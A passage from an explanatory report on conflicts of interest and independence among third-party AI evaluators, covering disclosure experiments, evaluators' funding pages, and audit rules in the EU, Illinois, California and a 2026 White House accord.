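| Average per jar | Paid for accuracy | Paid for high estimates, undisclosed | Paid for high estimates, disclosed |
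|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers also wrote down privately what they thought each jar was worth, and earned money if they were right. On average, their advice was $3.32 above their private figure when the conflict was undisclosed and $7.10 above it when the conflict was disclosed. Estimators who knew about the conflict moved only about $2.50 further from the advice, while the advice itself had risen by $4.

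Individual estimates in the third group were further from the true value than those in the other groups, but the high and low estimates cancelled out, so the group's average was only two cents off. The increases in the advisers' exaggeration and the estimators' errors after disclosure were statistically significant, while the fall in the estimators' earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

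Students are bad at valuing jars of coins, so Cain, Loewenstein and Moore ran a second experiment in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh or advised on them. This time each adviser worked with the same estimator for four rounds, and those disclosing a conflict had to write out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with an undisclosed conflict suggested $236,137, and those who disclosed it suggested $255,394. Unlike in the first experiment, the estimators discounted the advice significantly, but disclosure had a similar effect on earnings in both.

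Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. An adviser who expects people to discount her advice may exaggerate to compensate. She may also feel less guilty about misleading people who have been warned.

The estimators' side of the problem seems harder to fix. In another experiment in Cain's dissertation, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some read a warning that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

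Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledged that some experiments found disclosure helpful, and that feedback, sanctions and professional norms might reduce its bad effects. But they argued that the favourable experiments often made it unrealistically clear that the person disclosing a conflict was lying on purpose. This objection applies well to AI evaluation, because most people who trust an evaluator's honesty will think they have little to correct for, even though a fee can bias an honest person without her noticing.

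Reputation might restrain an adviser more than disclosure does. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran their own coin-jar experiment with advisers who had reputations to protect, and concluded that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But the clients in that experiment relied on the advice themselves, so they had a reason to prefer honest advisers. When an AI company hires an evaluator, other people need an honest answer more than the company does. Competition for the company's business could reward leniency, so it can't be relied on to keep evaluators honest.

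The coin-jar results probably apply less to a published evaluation than to a private briefing. Hundreds of people may read a public report, some of them experts, and the evaluator remains answerable for its mistakes for years. A client who gets confidential advice on AI chips is much less able to check it, like the students who had ten seconds to look at the jar.

Organisations should still disclose their conflicts, since outsiders can't investigate a conflict they don't know about. But if an organisation can easily remove a conflict, it should do that rather than only disclose it. If it can't remove the conflict, it should give readers some way to correct for it, such as by publishing the data or printing a second estimate, by someone with no stake, next to its own.

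Disclosure also doesn't help readers when authors leave it out. Cain's dissertation cites a 2001 survey that reported that scientific articles disclosed less than 1 percent of conflicts. The survey is old and covered science in general, so AI papers today may disclose a much larger share. AI papers usually name their authors' employers, which reveals the most obvious ties, but readers also need to know which authors own shares in a company or consult for one.

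### Good reasons to withhold something

Donors sometimes want privacy for reasons unrelated to influence. They may not want strangers to know how rich they are, or other charities to ask them for money. The organisation could then leave out the name and publish the amount, the year and whether the donor has a financial interest in AI companies. An outside auditor who knows the name could confirm the statement about the donor's financial interest.

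Governments may need secrecy while they draft a law, and companies while they prepare a product. Even the existence of a contract can be sensitive, because learning that an evaluator has started work for a company may tell people that a new model is coming. METR (2026) treats its funding and its relationships with AI companies as information that may need to stay confidential. These concerns are good reasons to delay disclosure, but rarely to withhold the information permanently. A contract could set a date for disclosure, such as the day the model launches or the government publishes its draft law, with a final deadline of a year. The organisation could then disclose on that date without asking anyone's permission.

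Fees are harder to disclose, because if Epoch AI published what Google DeepMind pays it, the next client might demand the same price. But US regulators decided in 2000 that audit firms should reveal how much each client paid them and for which services, because firms were earning large consulting fees from the companies they audited. An AI evaluator that charges the companies it judges has a similar conflict of interest.

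Ranges are a reasonable compromise if they are narrow enough. Suppose an organisation with an income of $10 million lists four AI companies that each paid it between $250,000 and $1 million. Together they could account for between 10 and 40 percent of its income, and a reader would worry much more about 40 percent. The organisation could keep the ranges for individual companies and publish the exact total for all four.

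Thresholds keep a list short, but people can exploit them. Cain warned that required disclosure can lead advisers to avoid the technical conditions that trigger it, even when this leaves them somewhat worse off. If an organisation discloses only contracts above $30,000, a client who wants to stay off the list can sign three for $25,000 each. The threshold should therefore apply to the total a client pays in a year.

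### A test for a funding page

A reader can learn a lot about an organisation's funding page by asking five questions:

1. Who is the largest funder, and roughly how much of the organisation's income does it provide?
2. What does the organisation get from the companies it studies or judges, including free use of their models?
3. What can each of those companies own, see early or block?
4. What does the page leave out?
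5. Do the entries match what the organisation and its partners have written elsewhere?

As of November 2026, Epoch AI's funding page gives the dates and amounts of donations, which show that Coefficient Giving provides nearly all of the listed donations. The page doesn't include fees or total income, so readers can't work out Coefficient Giving's exact share of Epoch AI's income.

Epoch AI names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic as clients, and gives a year and a short description for each project. It says that most of its funding comes from grants and donations, so its clients together must provide less than half. The page doesn't show how much each company pays, so OpenAI could provide 1 percent of Epoch AI's income or 20 percent. It also doesn't show whether any company gives Epoch AI free use of its models.

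The page is weakest on the third question. In it, Epoch AI commits to disclosing data access agreements with industry, but its 2024/25 entry for OpenAI reads only "Developing the FrontierMath benchmark". Readers have to find a separate statement to learn that OpenAI owns the problems and has most of the solutions, which Epoch AI could disclose by adding one line to the entry.

Epoch AI openly states both of its disclosure thresholds, but it isn't clear whether the $30,000 threshold applies to each engagement or to each client. If it applies to each engagement, a company could pay for nine projects at $29,000 each, or $261,000 in total, and never be disclosed.

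Answering the fifth question requires checking sources beyond the page. Epoch AI describes its work with EPRI there as a "joint report", but the white paper says that Epoch AI prepared it under contract. The 2024/25 entry for Google DeepMind also describes a "joint report", although Google DeepMind commissioned the work. Readers could easily take both for unpaid collaborations. Epoch AI could mark each project as paid or unpaid and state the combined share of its income that comes from AI companies, without revealing what any one of them paid.

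## Independence requirements in standards, laws and voluntary accords

Epoch AI and METR each wrote their own policies, so Epoch AI can leave fees off its funding page and METR can change its rule on donations. Governments and industry bodies have begun to write rules for outside evaluators. The most detailed rules apply to auditors who check whether a company obeys the law, and in the United States the first compulsory audits won't begin until 2028. Much of what METR and Apollo Research do today falls outside those rules.

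### Standards for evaluators

Some evaluators have written a standard for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, planned to release it at a launch event, according to Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*. METR says it contributed to the forum's AEF-1 standard.

Evaluators are well placed to write an independence standard because they know from experience which terms companies push for, such as a veto over publication. But they also have an interest in what the standard allows. An evaluator that relies on fees or free tokens is unlikely to support a ban on them. A company can also hire an evaluator that has never adopted the standard.

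Governments have also issued guidance. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of public bodies that work on testing advanced AI. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) provides guidance for third-party evaluators. Public bodies have less reason than evaluators to protect a particular business model, but some test models themselves and so also need the companies' cooperation.

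In the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), AI companies say they use outside assessments "where appropriate" to confirm safety claims, bring in expertise and add "methodological independence". An evaluator that chooses its own tests can have methodological independence even if the company provides all its funding. The words "where appropriate" also let each company decide whether to have an assessment at all.

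### The European Union

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets more demanding requirements for companies. Signing it is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

The safety chapter covers the most capable general-purpose models. A company that signs it agrees to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate such a model, in addition to its own staff. It can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a lot because the field has so few evaluators. If regulators define independence more strictly, fewer evaluators qualify, and a company can more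 easily say that it couldn't find one.

The Code also commits companies to giving some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, which implies that outsiders need free access to test them. This is a good reason for evaluators to accept free tokens for testing, but not for unrelated research.

The AI Act has stricter rules for its scientific panel, a group of experts who advise the European AI Office and can alert it to dangerous models. The European Commission chooses the members. Article 68 requires them to be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, not only the company they are examining. They may not take instructions from anyone, and each must publish a declaration of interests.

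The Commission can also appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, and they must meet the same conditions. Because the regulator picks the evaluator, this arrangement is closer to the Gujarat trial than anything METR or Apollo Research does now is. But the Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the Act only since August 2026, and it will probably use that power in a few serious cases, not for every new model.

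### Illinois

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI companies, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement, in SB 315 (the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), applies to any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The company must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first reaches that size, whichever is later.

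The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act, not whether its models are safe. The Act requires each company to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in one incident. Because the company sets its own danger thresholds, it could pass the audit with a weak framework.

The Act has three rules on conflicts of interest:

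- The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other.
- The company may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results.
- The auditor's report must name everyone who worked on the audit, explain how the auditor manages conflicts and disclose any that those people have.

The first rule is hard to apply because the Act doesn't define "financial interest". An auditor that owned a block of Anthropic shares would clearly break it. An auditor with savings in an index fund would also own a little of Anthropic, now that the company is listed, though it seems unlikely that legislators meant to exclude such an auditor. A narrow reading that counts only ownership creates a worse problem, because an auditor could then earn 90 percent of its income from one company and still audit that company.

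The rules also ban some organisational conflicts, but only require the auditor to disclose the personal conflicts of its staff. Under a literal reading, Nina could audit the company whose shares her husband owns, as long as the report disclosed the shares. The coin-jar experiments give some reason to doubt that disclosure is enough.

The auditor gets better access than most evaluators have today. The company must provide everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. But it may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and it may restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor without notes could struggle to defend a critical finding that the company later disputes.

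The company controls publication. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, and it may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security or public safety. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. State officials can ask to see the report, but the company may give them a redacted copy too. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR was able to tell readers that its findings depended on the missing evidence, but Illinois doesn't require its auditors to disclose this.

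The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a company that fails to get an independent audit, and up to $3 million for each later violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty would be at most 0.2 percent of that revenue, and for OpenAI or Google it would be trivial. Nobody licenses the auditors, and the penalties apply to the company, so an auditor that hides a conflict risks mainly its reputation.

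Under the Illinois Act, as in Gujarat's old system, the company chooses and pays its auditor, and it can hire a more lenient one the next year. The Act already makes large developers share the state's cost of administering it, so Illinois could have collected the auditors' fees in the same way and chosen the auditors itself.

The Act requires a large developer releasing a new model to state how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks, but its independence rules apply only to the annual auditor. A developer could therefore buy monitoring software from an evaluator, pay the same evaluator to test its model, and report the test as third-party involvement.

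### California

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) noted in July that neither California nor New York required independent audits of frontier companies. California enacted two laws on AI auditing on 9 September, but neither requires such audits. One regulates the auditors companies choose to hire, and the other lets the state give some of those auditors a mark of approval.

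The first law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" must be registered, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). These are audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A review of whether Anthropic follows its published safety framework might count, because California requires large developers to have such a framework and comply with it. A test of whether a model can write malicious software probably would not.

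The law's rules on conflicts are much fuller than those in Illinois:

- An auditor may not have any financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such an interest by itself.
- It may not audit its own work, such as a control that it designed or operated for the company.
- Nobody may seek, negotiate or accept a job at the company while working on the audit.
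- Someone who worked at the company and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before auditing it.

The rule against auditing one's own work would partly fill the gap that Apollo Research's published policy leaves on product sales. If a company relied on an Apollo Research monitor to meet a legal duty, the rule might bar Apollo Research from auditing that monitor. This could depend on whether Apollo Research had built the monitor for that company or sold the same product to everybody, since the rule covers work done "for the auditee".

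The final law's rule on jobs is weaker than the one in an earlier version of the bill, which barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. Under the final law, a researcher can seek a job there within days of signing the report.

Licensed accountants don't have to follow these rules if they comply with their own profession's standards. The exemption is reasonable because accountants have far more experience with independence than AI evaluators do. But two auditors of the same company could work under different rules, and a reader would need to know which set applied.

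AB 1405 requires auditors to give the company a report that describes any important gaps in their access or evidence, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the report. Members of the public can report misconduct to the state's Government Operations Agency, which can investigate and remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to fix the problem. This is an advantage over Illinois, where auditors face no comparable sanction. AB 1405 also bars auditors from punishing employees who report them.

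The second law, SB 813, concerns "independent verification organisations", auditors that the agency has designated as experts in assessing AI risks. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the scheme as voluntary and says it takes effect on 1 January. The agency has until the start of 2028 to develop criteria for choosing these organisations, so it may not designate any for some time.

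The agency must consider whether an applicant manages its conflicts and has no "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The applicant may charge that company reasonable market rates, but not a fee that depends on the results. Once designated, it must report each year any funding changes that affect its independence. A funder's identity could therefore become public even if the organisation would prefer not to name it on its website, although the law allows redactions for trade secrets.

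Companies might hire such an organisation because, if someone sues them over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed an approved standard counts as relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case. Under an earlier version of the bill, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. A lenient certifier would then have been worth a great deal of money to a company facing lawsuits, and companies have less to gain from one under the final law.

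### The promises of September 2026

Until these laws apply, American companies' own promises matter more. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Forbes reported in *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (2026) that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so no official can penalise a company for hiring an auditor with a serious conflict of interest, or no auditor at all.

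The accord is also unlikely to replace the audits in Illinois, because companies can abandon it and so it doesn't bind them to anything. Illinois law lets a company follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's own rules only if the federal rules require outside audits at least roughly as strict as the state's.

Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* for third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic immediately committed to this, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

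METR's team of six had access to Anthropic by mid-October. METR doesn't charge for this work, so its donors presumably bear most of the cost. Anthropic could still end the arrangement or choose a more lenient evaluator next time. But METR's team can publish without Anthropic's approval, which gives it a stronger position on publication than an Illinois auditor will have.

OpenAI's progress is harder to judge. METR's test of OpenAI's monitoring systems, published in October, lasted only three weeks, so it did not amount to a permanent team. Apollo Research's four-month pilot with OpenAI looks closer to what Altman promised. Apollo Research usually charges for its work, so OpenAI may be paying at least one of its evaluators, whereas Anthropic does not pay the METR team working there. Both companies could reasonably call these people embedded evaluators despite this financial difference.

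### Testing the rules on two evaluators

Suppose two evaluators want to audit the same company in 2029. The first charges a fixed fee of $250,000, which is a normal market price and a fifth of its income. The second charges nothing, but each year it uses $400,000 worth of free tokens from the company for unrelated research that it would have to cancel without them. Neither has any other tie to the company.

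| Rule | Paid evaluator | Unpaid evaluator with free tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | Allowed | Allowed if "financial interest" means ownership, otherwise unclear |
| California's register (AB 1405) | Probably allowed | Depends on whether the tokens would reasonably be expected to impair its independence |
| California's designation (SB 813) | Probably allowed, once the agency sets its criteria | Doubtful, because it may depend on the company to operate |
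| EU scientific panel | Its staff would probably not qualify | Unclear for its staff |
| White House accord | No enforceable barrier | No enforceable barrier |

Paid evaluators fit the state laws more easily than unpaid ones. Lawmakers seem to have had ordinary auditing firms in mind. Such firms charge fees, so all three laws expressly permit payment, but none mentions free tokens. AB 1405's exception for reasonable pay covers only what an auditor receives for the audit, so tokens for other research fall outside it. An evaluator that refuses fees to protect its independence but accepts free tokens could therefore find it harder to prove that it is independent.

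This result is partly fair, because the unpaid evaluator would lose more by angering the company ($400,000 worth of research) than the paid one would ($250,000). But the laws produce it by accident, and they would treat the paid evaluator in much the same way if the fee made up four-fifths of its income. None of them limits how much of an auditor's income may come from one company, although California could argue that such a large fee impairs independence.

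California's agency can still fix this, because AB 1405 allows it to adopt further independence standards and SB 813 leaves it to write the criteria for designation. It could allow free tokens that an evaluator uses for the audit itself, and count all other tokens as income from the company at their public price. It could then set a single limit on the share of an evaluator's income that may come from any company it audits. With a limit of 10 percent, the paid evaluator would have to find more clients before taking the job. The unpaid one would need an annual income of at least $4 million, including the value of the tokens, or would have to start paying for some of them.
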